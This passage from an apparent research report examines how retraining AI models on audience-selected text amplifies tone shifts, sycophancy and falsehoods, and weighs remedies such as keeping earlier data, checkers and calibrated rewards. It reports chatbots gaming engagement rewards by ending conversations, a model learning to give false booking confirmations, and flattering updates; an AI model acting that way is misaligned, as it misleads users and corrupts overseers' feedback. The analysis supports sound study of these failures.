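Instructions clearly affect tone. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment, nearly all the angry posts still read as angry after 100 steps, but only 59 per cent did once the model had rewritten them for a human reader. Most of the rest became hopeful. Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that a model trained to be helpful treats "helpful to a human" as "positive". The freer tasks in the study of six models also led to more positive text.

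*CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite human arguments, found that when Llama 3.1 was asked to improve texts, it made 335 clearly more negative and 211 clearly more positive. The originals were mildly positive on average, and the rewrites were slightly closer to neutral.

Even so, the wording of the instruction is unlikely to explain the whole conflict. The 2023 instruction was to make a story shorter, and the 2026 instruction was to share the important parts. Neither mentions emotion, and both give the model reason to leave things out. But Acerbi and Stubbersfield acknowledge that they did not test other wordings.

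Chain length explains even less. ChatGPT's bias appeared at the first step, and most of the muting in the 2026 experiment happened within the first ten steps. But longer chains can change how models compare. In one task from Perez and colleagues, Mistral's texts were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama model after one step but much more toxic after nine, so a single-step test would have favored the worse model for repeated use.

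### Real news

Piers Kelly's objection to the human experiments, that a story needs something to go wrong, also applies to models. News reports contain more background that a model can drop or soften. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used the summary buttons in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet on 13,777 political articles from 15 American outlets. Each browser summarized each article once, which gave 41,331 summaries.

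The summaries were calmer overall, but they reduced anger more often than fear. When an article expressed anger, 56 per cent of summaries expressed less of it. When an article expressed fear, only 21 per cent of summaries expressed less of it. Fear was also introduced in 12 per cent of summaries where the article had none, while anger appeared in 2 per cent of summaries of articles without it. For articles on immigration, crime and the Middle East, the summaries introduced fear at about the same rate as they reduced it.

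Some of these changes are probably measurement errors. The model that labelled emotions matched human labels in 80 per cent of cases for anger and 74 per cent for fear. If it wrongly labels a calm article as fearful, an equally calm summary will seem to have reduced the fear.

The researchers read 70 articles without fear whose summaries were more fearful in all three browsers. The most common reason was that a summary stated a criticism, tension or threat more directly and weakened the hedges around it. For example, one article first reported that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started, but the summaries began with the outbreak. Summaries that became more negative generally kept the criticism and dropped the mitigating context. Invented content was rarely the cause.

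Older models don't consistently make news more negative or more positive. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), GPT-3.5 and several Llama models changed the framing of about 15 per cent of the texts they summarised. In news interviews, changes from neutral to negative were almost as common as changes from negative to neutral. GPT-3.5 is closely related to the 2023 ChatGPT, so this result suggests that the original stories contributed to the earlier finding.

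In the browser study, summaries also removed clickbait or sensationalism from 87 per cent of the articles that contained it, and 78 per cent of highly engaging articles became less engaging when summarised. These models therefore tone down the exciting style that audiences click on.

### Calm wording, threatening events

The remaining explanation is that the studies measured different things. Acerbi and Stubbersfield recorded which events remained, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara rated how emotional the wording was, and a summary can keep every threatening event while describing it calmly.

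Suppose a local newspaper reports that furious parents want answers about a horrifying poison in their children's water. Engineers found lead above the legal limit in 2 of 40 school taps, and pupils had drunk from both for three months. The other 38 taps were clean, every pupil's blood test was normal, and the council replaced both taps the same day. A model might condense the story to: "Two school taps contained lead above the legal limit, and pupils drank from them for three months."

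The summary sounds calmer than the article but gives parents more reason to worry. A researcher who counted events would correctly find a strong bias for threat, because the model kept both threatening facts and dropped all three reassuring ones. If the same researcher rated emotion instead, they would correctly find that the model muted the text, because the fury and horror are gone.

This explanation fits the browser study well. Anger often comes from a writer's adjectives or from quotations, which a summary can leave out. Fear more often comes from the event itself, so it is harder to remove without leaving out the event. The explanation also fits the rapid disappearance of rude language in the six-model study, since a model can make a sentence polite without changing the facts in it.

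It does not explain everything. If a post about leaving a job in disgust ends up hopeful, its content has changed as well as its tone, because feeling is often the main content of personal writing. The instruction to address a human reader had the same effect on many anxious posts.

When a model rewrites news and health summaries, it probably counters one audience preference and reinforces another. It would tone down the bacon draft's claim that breakfast could be killing you. It would be unlikely to soften the percentage draft, whose wording is already calm, and it might remove any remaining reassurance. The alarming content would then read like sober reporting, making it harder for an editor to notice.

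### When emotional words increase

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the finding that models mute emotion. The study used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and revised after expert feedback. The researchers gave the original drafts and the same feedback to small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compared the results.

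The students' revisions changed the frequency of emotional words by less than 5 per cent in most categories. The models' revisions contained 37 to 54 per cent more positive words and 24 to 38 per cent more negative ones. The paper's introduction describes the increase as "roughly doubling", which overstates the paper's figures. The increases were larger without expert feedback.

These figures come from counting words on a fixed list, which is a poor measure of a text's tone. In the sentence "Self-driving cars reduce fatal accidents", it would probably count "fatal" and "accidents" as negative, although the claim is reassuring. The models also replaced personal, conversational writing with denser prose, cutting pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent and using 57 to 90 per cent more adjectives. Using fewer words like "I" and "they" leaves room for more words that could appear on an emotion list, even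 if the tone is detached.

In the study's other experiment, people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, some with the help of a model. Heavy users of the model produced 69 per cent more essays that took no side than people who wrote alone. A count of emotional words is therefore a poor guide to a writer's position, because an essay can contain many such words and still avoid an opinion.

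The models did change some conclusions. One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. A model that was supposed to correct only the grammar wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, a reversal that counting emotional words would hardly detect.

### Claims with a label

Tone may also depend on whether a model treats an alarming claim as true. In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki, 2026), four small models read 1,000 false and 1,000 true headlines and rated how they would feel if they were capable of emotions. One false headline claimed that a retired British agent had confessed to assassinating Princess Diana. Each model read every headline in two separate conversations, once without a label and once with a label marking it as true or false.

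The models gave false headlines mostly negative ratings when the headlines were unlabelled, but three of the four gave mostly positive ratings when a label identified them as false. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "confident" over "neutral" or "confused" for 22 per cent of unlabelled false headlines and 99.6 per cent of labelled ones. Labelling true headlines as true made little difference, as one would expect if the models already treated them as true.

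The ratings describe simulated feelings, and the models did not retell anything. Still, the result suggests that experiments might disagree because models handle a danger differently in a story, a news report and a debunked rumour. In the selection loop, most false claims reach the next model without being labelled false. If models write as the ratings suggest, they would pass on an unlabelled false alarm in the same tone as a real one.

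### An experiment to decide between the explanations

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2023 experiments on current models. *Large Language Models Show Human-like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments* (Acerbi and Stubbersfield, 2025), presented at a conference in July 2025, still reported the original ChatGPT results. OpenAI has since replaced the version tested, so researchers would have to use open models from the same period instead.

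A simple repeat would show whether newer models still favour threats, but not why the results differ. To explain the difference, researchers would need many reports that each contain equally important threatening, reassuring and neutral events. They would write every report in both emotional and flat wording, and as both news and fiction. Models from before and after preference training would retell each version under several instructions, including the two from 2023 and 2026. The researchers would record which events survived and how emotional the wording was after 1, 3, 10 and 50 steps.

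If measurement explains the conflict, every model should keep threatening events longer than reassuring ones while making the wording calmer, whatever the instruction. If preference training is responsible, the bias for threatening events should shrink after training. If the instruction matters most, the same model should reverse its behaviour when the instruction changes. A bias that appears in fiction but not in news would mean the original stories produced it.

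The number of reports matters more than the number of chains. Suppose the true advantage of negative events is 12 percentage points, as in the 2023 study, but varies between reports with a standard deviation of 30 points. The researchers would then need about 50 reports for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Running more chains on a single report would only measure that report more precisely.

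Researchers should also ask people to estimate the danger after reading either the original or the final version. If the final version is calmer but its readers think the danger is greater, the model's muted tone is not offsetting the audience's preference for alarm.

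## Does the kind of feedback decide the kind of falsehood?

Whether an audience prefers alarm may depend on how people give feedback. The same person might click on a frightening headline, choose not to share the article, and then thank a chatbot for saying there is no need to worry. If people generally behave like this, each of the views described so far may be right about a different kind of feedback. Alarming falsehoods would accumulate where models learn from clicks, and flattering ones where they learn from private ratings. The sceptics would be right about what people share under their own names.

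The proposal is plausible because people know different things when they choose and face different consequences. Someone who clicks has usually seen only a headline, so a false headline can succeed even if the article corrects it. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer has read it, but seldom its source. Nobody else sees that rating, whereas a person who shares a post also thinks about how others will react. A buyer bears the consequences of a mistake when the product arrives, but a voter rarely does, because one vote almost never changes an election result.

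### The same posts ranked in two ways

To test the proposal, researchers need to change the feedback signal while keeping the texts comparable. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, nearly did this with 806 American Twitter users. Twitter's ranking predicted which posts a user would engage with, for example by reposting, replying or lingering. The researchers collected the first ten posts this ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent posts from accounts that person followed. Participants then went through all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

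The posts that Twitter chose expressed more anger than the most recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political posts. The increases in sadness and anxiety were about half as large as the overall increase in anger. The chosen posts were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents. Yet participants had less desire to see the political posts that Twitter chose than the recent ones, so the political posts selected for engagement were not the ones they preferred on reflection.

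The researchers next took each person's twenty or so posts and picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. These posts expressed more happiness than Twitter's selection and less anger, sadness and anxiety. They were also less partisan, but mainly because fewer came from the other side. They contained less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side.

These results support the proposal for anger but count against it for hostility to opponents, which did well under both signals. The comparison probably understates the effect of the signal, because Twitter had already chosen about half of the posts available for the second ranking. Milli and colleagues did not check whether any post was true, so their study shows how a signal changes tone but not how it affects accuracy.

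### Likes, outrage and the size of the audience

Feedback can also change what people write. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues analysed 12.7 million posts by 7,331 Twitter users. They counted a post as outraged if it responded to a perceived moral wrong with anger, disgust or contempt, and either blamed someone or called for them to be punished. When a user's outraged posts received twice as many likes and shares as usual, their model predicted that the user would express 2 to 3 per cent more outrage the next day.

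Politically engaged users showed a smaller effect for negative posts in general than for outrage, and other users showed it only for outrage. Public approval may therefore encourage accusations more than it encourages gloomy news.

Two experiments with 120 people each tested whether feedback causes the change. Participants scrolled through a feed, which for some contained only neutral posts. They then chose 30 times between an outraged post and a neutral one, with instructions to earn as many likes as possible. They learned to favor whichever type earned more likes. Because the experimenters set this goal, the result shows that people can learn what an audience rewards, but not how much they care about it in daily life.

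A writer who chooses among AI drafts could learn the same way, so likes could influence later models even if no developer collected them.

The same kind of feedback can favour different content depending on who is posting. In *Negative expressions are shared more on Twitter for public figures*, Schöne, Garcia and colleagues (2023) compared 6,678 public figures with an equal number of ordinary users who posted about as often. Negativity was associated with a larger increase in reposts for public figures, and the increase was largest for politicians, followed by news outlets. But public figures wrote slightly fewer negative posts than ordinary users.

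Follower numbers and political content statistically accounted for the difference. The researchers treat a large following as a sign of weak ties, and cite earlier work in which people shared negative content more with weak ties and positive content more with close ones. Reposts may therefore favour good news among friends but accusations among a politician's million followers. Widely followed accounts also produce many of the posts that other people copy, so text collected from the web could overrepresent the settings where negative posts spread most.

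### Chatbots trained on real users' reactions

The best evidence from AI systems in public use is about private ratings. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot to earn heart-shaped "love" reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They compared three versions that differed only in whether training gave these reactions no weight, moderate weight or large weight. Each version answered at least a million user requests.

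The version with the largest weight received 28 per cent more love reactions than the version with zero weight. Its tone was more cheerful, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. A separate reward model scored it 16 per cent lower for helpfulness. Users often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and the model learned to end conversations. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7 to 2.8 per cent, and in some conversations the model said goodbye at every turn. Replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Under the retraining rule, a phrase with a weight of 2 would take two rounds to spread that far.

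The study provides less evidence about truth. Users also gave hearts to factual answers that they thought were correct, but Han and colleagues found that the reward model was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones. If two answers are equally warm and one is false, a reward like this gives the true answer little or no advantage, so it would do little to stop the model's own fabrications from accumulating.

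*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published case to a selection loop with a human audience. Meta developed fifteen versions of a model that plays characters in social chats. It tested the first seven internally and released the other eight on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger between 2024 and 2025. In each cycle, developers collected conversations with the current version. Trained annotators then ranked alternative replies by how engaging they were. The developers trained reward models on these rankings, and trained the next version on replies that the reward models scored highly.

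Seven of the eight released versions increased user engagement in week-long trials. Over the fifteen versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent. The share with emojis more than tripled, spiking around the eleventh and twelfth versions before the developers reduced it. Lecturing and unnecessary refusals became less common. These changes fit the prediction that private approval favours warmth and agreement.

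The twelfth version is an example of a reward diverging from what people want. One reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 71 per cent of the time, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues also found that thumbs-up clicks clustered at the end of conversations, where flattery is common, so they did not use predicted clicks as a direct training reward.

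Emojis also increased because the model imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation. In one test, the researchers hid all emojis from the reward model, so including them could not raise a reply's score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, which is transformation without selection in the terms of the Price equation.

The project cannot show which falsehoods accumulate, because its main measures of live replies covered tone, length, format and refusals but not truth. The seventh version scored 79.5 per cent on a general-knowledge test, against 83.6 per cent for the model it was built on. But most test scores were stable or improved between the second and seventh versions, so there is no sign of a growing loss of knowledge. Developers also intervened in every cycle, started again from the same base model and mixed in its original training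 data, each of which should slow a build-up.

Other experiments lack a human audience, repeated training or both. Han and colleagues had real users but compared versions from a single round. El and Zou had neither real users nor repeated training, and each of their simulated audiences judged a different kind of text, so their results cannot separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the text. Williams and colleagues trained their model repeatedly, and it learned to give false booking confirmations, but their users were also simulated.

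No published experiment appears to have measured how the truth of AI text changes over several rounds of retraining on human choices. In two studies, people selected AI images over many generations, but neither setting involved claims that could be false. In *Collaborative Interactive Evolution of Art in the Latent Space* (2024), participants scored pictures from 1 to 10 over 25 generations. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (2026) follows users of the website Artbreeder as they like and remix one another's images.

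### Public posts by chatbots and AI agents

Public sharing of AI text has influenced later models at least once. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) recounts the case of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in conversations with a Microsoft chatbot. Users posted the strangest exchanges, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of other companies' models. A few lines of prompting could later produce similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. The case concerns a personality rather than a factual claim, and nobody measured how much the sharing contributed.

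*The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that agreeable posts attract upvotes and rise in the rankings on Moltbook, a social network modelled on Reddit where AI agents write the posts and cast the votes. Training a model on Moltbook posts lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. This result covers the posts as a whole, so it does not show that the votes caused the drop.

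The votes carried little information. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 54 per cent of posts received no upvotes and that downvotes amounted to 0.6 per cent of upvotes. Downvotes this rare cannot do much to discourage false posts.

Studies also seem to disagree about whether the agents respond to votes. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they posted more after a highly upvoted post and then drifted from their assigned personalities. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) compared each agent's new posts with its earlier successes and failures, and found that the new posts moved no closer to the successes. These findings can both be right, since an agent can post more and drift from its assigned personality without moving towards what earned votes. Either way, Moltbook is weak evidence about feedback loops with human readers.

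### Predictions for five signals

The table lists the proposal's predictions. "Direct" evidence comes from human choices under the signal in question. "Inferred" evidence comes from simulated audiences or a related kind of choice, and "absent" means that no known study has tested the prediction.

| Signal | Content rewarded | Falsehood expected | How easily the audience can detect it | Evidence |
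|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private rating | Warm, agreeable answers that sound complete | False reassurance, undeserved praise, agreement with the user's mistakes | Hard: one person sees the answer, usually without the source | Content: direct. Falsehood: direct but mixed |
| Click | Negative or surprising headlines | Exaggerated headlines, extreme cases presented as typical | Fairly easy after opening the article, but the click already counts | Content: direct for negativity. Falsehood: absent |
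| Public share | Outrage, novelty, hostility to opponents | Invented motives and accusations | Mixed: opponents can object in public, but motives are hard to disprove | Content: direct. Falsehood: direct for false stories in general, inferred for accusations |
| Purchase | Specific, confident product claims | Invented features, overstated quality | Easy on delivery for materials, hard for health benefits | Content: direct, from one survey. Falsehood: inferred |
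| Political vote | Populist language, many supporting facts | Invented figures, false claims about opponents | Hard: voters cannot see what the other candidate would have done | Content: inferred. Falsehood: inferred and inconsistent |

The evidence on how content affects clicks comes from the Upworthy headline tests, where negative words attracted readers but words associated with fear did not. This counts against any prediction that clicks favour threats in particular. The entry for private ratings is mixed because Chatbot Arena voters favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, while Community Alignment annotators slightly disfavoured it.

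### One council report under three signals

Suppose a council lowers the speed limit on 40 streets for a year. Injuries fall from 50 to 44, and the council warns in its report that a change this small could easily be chance. On one of the streets, they rise from one to three.

When users rate answers privately, the errors depend on who asks. A driver who asks a chatbot whether the trial was a waste of time approves of the answer "Yes, it made no difference". A parent who asks whether the new limit is protecting children approves of "Yes, it cut injuries by 12 per cent". Each answer replaces an uncertain result with a definite one that the user hoped for. A model trained on both learns to infer the user's opinion from the question.

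A website that selects for clicks might choose the headline "Injuries triple on street with new speed limit", which is true of that street but misleading about the speed limit trial as a whole. Readers can learn from the article that the number rose from one to three, but by then the website has recorded their click. A later model trained on such headlines would learn to begin with the most extreme case in a report.

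When posts are selected by public sharing, the winner might be "The council knew its speed limit had failed and hid the figures to punish drivers". The report contains no evidence that the council hid anything or wanted to punish anyone. Drivers who share the post can express anger and show loyalty to other drivers. Publishing the figures would disprove the claim that the council hid them, but no document could settle what councillors secretly wanted. A later model would learn to attribute disappointing results to bad intentions.

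The kind of feedback determines much of the distortion in this example, but every version omits the warning about chance. Models tend to drop caveats when they condense a text, so this omission may be the distortion that depends least on the kind of feedback.

### Accusations that please a group

The post about the council is both alarming and flattering, since it tells drivers they were right to be suspicious. Claims with both qualities could spread faster than claims with only one. Suppose each quality multiplies a text's weight by 1.2, so a text with both has a weight of 1.44. At first, 97 per cent of texts are plain, 1 per cent are only alarming, 1 per cent are only flattering, and 1 per cent are both. After twenty rounds of the retraining rule, texts with both qualities make up 89 per cent of output, while the only-alarming and only-flattering texts make up 2 per cent each. The calculation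 assumes the two effects are independent, which no experiment has tested.

The available evidence suggests that hostility to another group is unusually persistent across different kinds of feedback. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and political identity, cites work in which such hostility strongly predicted engagement across platforms. In the study by Milli and colleagues, it also persisted when users chose deliberately. A developer who replaced clicks with considered ratings might therefore remove much of the general anger but keep the accusations against other groups.

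That preference may still be weak. Milli and colleagues repeated their ranking by stated preference, but broke ties in favor of posts that weren't hostile to opponents. Hostile content fell sharply, apparently because many users had a civil post available that they wanted just as much.

### Divided audiences

Groups that enjoy accusations against each other could create a separate attractor for each group, depending partly on whether they share a model. Suppose 5 per cent of texts attack group A, 5 per cent attack group B, and the rest are neutral. Each group gives a weight of 1.5 to attacks on its rival, 0.5 to attacks on itself, and 1 to neutral texts. If the groups are equally large and one model learns from both, their preferences cancel and the shares never change. If each group has its own model, attacks on the rival reach 76 per cent of that model's output in ten rounds.

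The balance in the shared model is easily upset. If people were indifferent to attacks on their own group (a weight of 1) instead of avoiding them, both kinds of attack would grow. Falahati and colleagues' result for opposed audiences describes how such a mixture can then last.

Human networks already show some of this separation. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* reports that moral and emotional language spreads more within ideological networks than between them. Brady and colleagues found more outrage among users whose contacts were politically extreme, even after accounting for the users' own politics. Those users also responded less to likes. In the experiments, people who had just scrolled through a mostly outraged feed favoured an outraged post by about five to one on their first choice, before receiving any feedback. Once a group has settled on a form, its members may keep producing it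 by imitation after the extra likes stop.

Most models fall between the shared and separate cases, because models built for different audiences also learn from one another's text. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) studies two image models that train on curated pictures, real pictures and each other's output. Its experiments use images, so the effect of this mixing on false claims remains unknown.

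### Observations that would refute the predictions

The prediction for private ratings would be wrong if users reliably preferred answers that corrected their mistakes to equally polite answers that agreed with them. The Community Alignment result is slight evidence that they do. The prediction for clicks would be wrong if accurate and exaggerated headlines for the same article, matched for tone, attracted equal numbers of readers, since clicks would then select only for tone.

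Invented accusations should spread further than accurate criticism of the same people, mainly among opponents of the accused. If they spread equally well among the accused, novelty would be a better explanation than group loyalty. The prediction for purchases would be wrong if false product claims sold no more than equally detailed true ones, or if sellers who counted returns ended up with as many false claims as sellers who did not. In the second case, buyers' ability to detect the falsehood would not matter in the way the table assumes. The prediction for votes could be tested similarly by showing real voters equally detailed speeches, some with true figures and some with invented ones. If the invented figures won no extra support, the increases that El and Zou found with some simulated electorates would be a poor guide to elections.

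Two results would undermine the whole proposal. The same false versions might win whether people rated, clicked on or shared the same set of texts, in which case the kind of feedback would matter little. Or different versions might win, but the models trained on them might still make the same errors. The models' own rewriting would then determine which falsehoods accumulate.

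## What would slow or reverse the build-up

Better feedback will do little if models' own rewriting determines which falsehoods accumulate, and more careful rewriting will only delay the build-up if audiences' choices determine it. A remedy can change the training data, the question put to audiences, the reward computed from their answers, or the text itself, but each of these changes addresses some distortions and leaves others to grow.

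### Keeping earlier data

The simplest remedy is to keep old training text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and then trained a fresh model. The models got worse at predicting held-out stories when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed as good or improved when the researchers added the new stories to everything collected so far. More data alone did not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when a larger set of new stories replaced the old ones.

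In a simplified version of the problem, each model fits a straight-line relationship. If new data replace the old each round, every round adds as much error as the first, so ten rounds produce about ten times the error of one. If new data are added to the old, round *i* adds only 1/*i*² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds about 1.64, so the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first round.

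When audiences select the text that is added, it is slanted as well as noisy, so distortion can keep growing even if the older text is kept. Suppose 5 per cent of the original summaries are exaggerated, readers are 1.2 times as likely to choose an exaggerated summary as any other, and each round adds a batch of chosen summaries as large as the original collection. After twenty rounds, 8 per cent of the accumulated text is exaggerated, compared with 67 per cent if each batch replaces the last. The share continues to rise, to about 16 per cent after 1,000 rounds. Larger batches speed this up. If each new batch is as large as everything before it, the share reaches 26 per cent after twenty rounds.

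*Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar limit for political slant, where keeping earlier data slowed the growth of the slant but did not reverse it. The models continued news articles, and each new model trained on the previous one's continuations. The researchers also reduced the share of left-leaning articles in every round, to simulate the loss of readers whom the model served badly. With Llama 3.1, the proportion of continuations that a classifier labelled right-leaning rose from 56 to 71 per cent in three rounds. When the researchers used real text instead of the model's, it rose to 60 per cent.

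For their own remedy, Wang and colleagues generated four continuations of each article, scored them for fluency and similarity to the real continuation, and drew more samples from the under-represented side. The remedy reduced the slant more than keeping earlier data did, but keeping earlier data worked better on a second task, which measured a preference for uncreative answers. The similarity score needs real articles, so some of the benefit may come from outside information rather than from the selection rule. The researchers warn that badly chosen rules could introduce their own bias.

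Other results are less favourable to mixing in synthetic text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on accumulated data end up worse than models trained only on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Neither result contradicts Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model can stop improving without getting steadily worse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a minimum ratio of human to synthetic data for stable training, similar to the threshold in the earlier reference-data calculation.

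Old data also go out of date. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, trained a small language model on the home cities of 2,000 fictional people and moved some of them between rounds. In one test, 40 per cent moved each time and 30 per cent of the training text was fresh. Models that continued from their predecessor's weights named a former city for 21 per cent of people and the current one for 28 per cent. Models that restarted from the original weights named a former city for 8 per cent and the current one for 12 per cent. Restarting limited the growth of traits in Roe and colleagues' experiments, but in this test it also made models less likely to name the current city. An archive of health pages would preserve caveats that later versions dropped, but also advice that later trials overturned.

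Developers can choose what the reference data contain as well as how much to use. If 40 per cent of the training text is reference data and three-quarters of that includes caveats, an ideal learner will include caveats in at least 30 per cent of its output, whatever readers choose. Wei and colleagues use this worst-case minimum to find the cheapest mixture of reference data that protects several features at once. That mixture needs at most one more kind of text than the number of features.

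### How good a checker must be

A developer can also check synthetic text before training on it. Suppose readers again give exaggerated summaries a weight of 1.2, and the model exaggerates 1 in 100 of the accurate summaries it retells. Without a checker, accurate summaries eventually disappear. The table shows what happens if a checker passes every accurate summary and rejects some of the exaggerated ones in each round.

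| Exaggerated summaries rejected | Final exaggerated share of output |
|---|---|
| 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The turning point is at 17.5 per cent. Even a poor checker can succeed because its small advantage compounds, as the readers' preference does. Guo and colleagues cite a related finding from *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) that the benefit of verification changes abruptly at a certain level of quality.

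The checker must reject exaggerated text more often than accurate text. Discarding 30 per cent of all text at random does not help. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, filtering by quality preserved the language's structure, but random filtering did not.

Keeping the most typical text is not enough either. Le kept the half of each model's output to which the model assigned the highest probability. After ten rounds, only 5 per cent of the original rare words remained, compared with 57 per cent when Le kept a random half. In a simpler model, filtering for rare words preserved more of them but also kept the errors around them. Typicality is therefore a poor substitute for what Riis calls a normative standard, such as correctness.

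Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Pride and Prejudice* that all six language models they examined tended to favour their own output. Repeated self-revision amplified this bias, but accurate outside feedback reduced it. Guo and colleagues recommend a checker from a different model family, and used one to confirm their own result.

Most fact-checking takes each claim in a summary and looks for support in the source. The comforting draft of the heart study would pass, because 988 of every 1,000 daily meat-eaters did stay free of the condition. To find omissions, a checker must also look for each of the source's caveats in the summary. The checker must then judge which omissions matter, since every summary leaves something out. A workable rule would be to reject omissions that make a remaining claim stronger than the source supports. Slanted emphasis needs another test, such as comparing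 how many of the source's alarming and reassuring facts the summary keeps.

A checker that finds only one kind of distortion can help another to spread. Suppose 5 per cent of summaries contain an invention, another 5 per cent omit a crucial caveat, and readers are 1.2 times as likely to select either kind as an accurate summary. After twenty rounds, each kind makes up about 40 per cent of output. If a checker rejects 90 per cent of inventions each round but misses every omission, inventions almost vanish and omissions rise to 68 per cent, because they take up most of the share that inventions would have had.

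### Asking audiences a different question

Checking removes text after audiences have chosen it, but developers can instead change when and how they ask people to choose. The traveller with the false booking confirmation clicked thumbs-up because it had not yet caused any trouble. Under *hindsight feedback*, people rate an answer after its consequences are known. Because real consequences can take months, Liang and colleagues (2025) simulated plausible ones in *RLHS* and showed them to evaluators before asking for a rating. In simulated advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses, models trained this way served users better than models trained on immediate ratings.

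Judging answers in hindsight should reduce false confirmations and invented product features, but it would help the bacon-eater less, because he may never find out that the advice he got was wrong. Simulating his future helps only if the model running the simulation already has information about the risk.

An *accuracy prompt* makes people think about whether news is true before they decide what to share. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation* (2022) combines 20 experiments by Pennycook and Rand's group, with 26,863 participants in total. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by about 10 per cent. If that reduction applied to a falsehood with a weight of 1.2, its weight would fall to 1.08, and it would take 38 rounds instead of 16 to grow from 5 per cent of output to half. The prompt would reverse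 the growth only if the original weight were below about 1.11. It also would not help when readers cannot tell that a caveat is missing.

Expert raters might notice such a gap, but they are expensive. Suppose experts are half as likely to choose an exaggerated summary as an accurate one, while ordinary raters are still 1.2 times as likely to choose it. Experts would have to make about 29 per cent of the choices to stop exaggeration from spreading while it is rare. Software that compares an answer with its source could help ordinary raters judge more like experts. In the earlier example, unaided raters missed all three invented claims 73 per cent of the time. A tool with a 50 per cent chance of flagging each invention would miss all three only 12.5 per cent of the time.

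Neither approach deals with accusations that a group enjoys and believes, but ranking by agreement across opposed groups is meant to. Community Notes, which lets users of X (formerly Twitter) add context to posts, selects notes this way. Its algorithm models each rating using the average rating, the rater's leniency, the note's general helpfulness, and how well the note's viewpoint matches the rater's. It attributes praise from one side mostly to matching viewpoints, so a note scores well for helpfulness only if people who usually disagree with each other support it.

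Slaughter and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* that reposts fell by almost half after a note appeared on a post. Over the post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12 per cent, because much of the sharing had already happened. In a selection loop, a late note would leave most of the earlier shares in the training data.

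A developer could apply the same principle when choosing training text. In the earlier example of two opposed audiences, an accurate summary died out even though both audiences gave it a weight of 1.4. Each partisan summary had a weight of 2 from one audience and 1 from the other. If the developer ranked each summary by the lower of its two weights, the accurate one would win by 1.4 to 1. This method would not remove errors that both audiences like or fail to notice. For example, meat-eaters and vegetarians might agree on a summary that leaves out the smoking.

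### Changing the reward

Developers still have to turn the answers into a reward and decide how far training may move the model to increase it. Preference training already penalises departures from a starting model, but the choice of starting model can matter more than the strength of the penalty. Suppose exaggerated summaries start at 5 per cent of output, with a weight of 1.2 and a penalty of 1. If every round of training penalises distance from the original model and the raters' tastes stay the same, the share rises to 5.9 per cent and stays there. If each round instead penalises distance from the previous round's model, the share compounds as it does under the retraining rule.

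Keeping a model close to a fixed starting point limits the sycophancy and exaggeration that come from ratings, but it also preserves any faults the original model had, such as a habit of dropping caveats. To correct those faults, developers need to reward accuracy separately, so that a pleasant tone can't offset an invented claim. They could also reward calibration, which means that claims made with 70 per cent confidence are true about 70 per cent of the time.

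The *Brier score* measures calibration by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose 30 per cent of projects like the library renovation go over budget. A model that says such a project will certainly go over budget has an average penalty of 0.70. One that gives a 30 per cent chance has an average penalty of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A reward based on this score would favour the 30 per cent forecast even if readers preferred certainty. However, developers can calculate the score only for claims that eventually prove true or false, and it does not penalise a model for leaving a topic out.

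After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would steer training away from sycophancy, test for it before releases, and block a release over worrying behaviour even if user trials looked good. The last promise addresses the mistake that let the update through. These measures are better suited to a sudden change than to a slow one, because if each update makes a model slightly more flattering, every version may look acceptable next to the one before it.

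### Keeping summaries close to their sources

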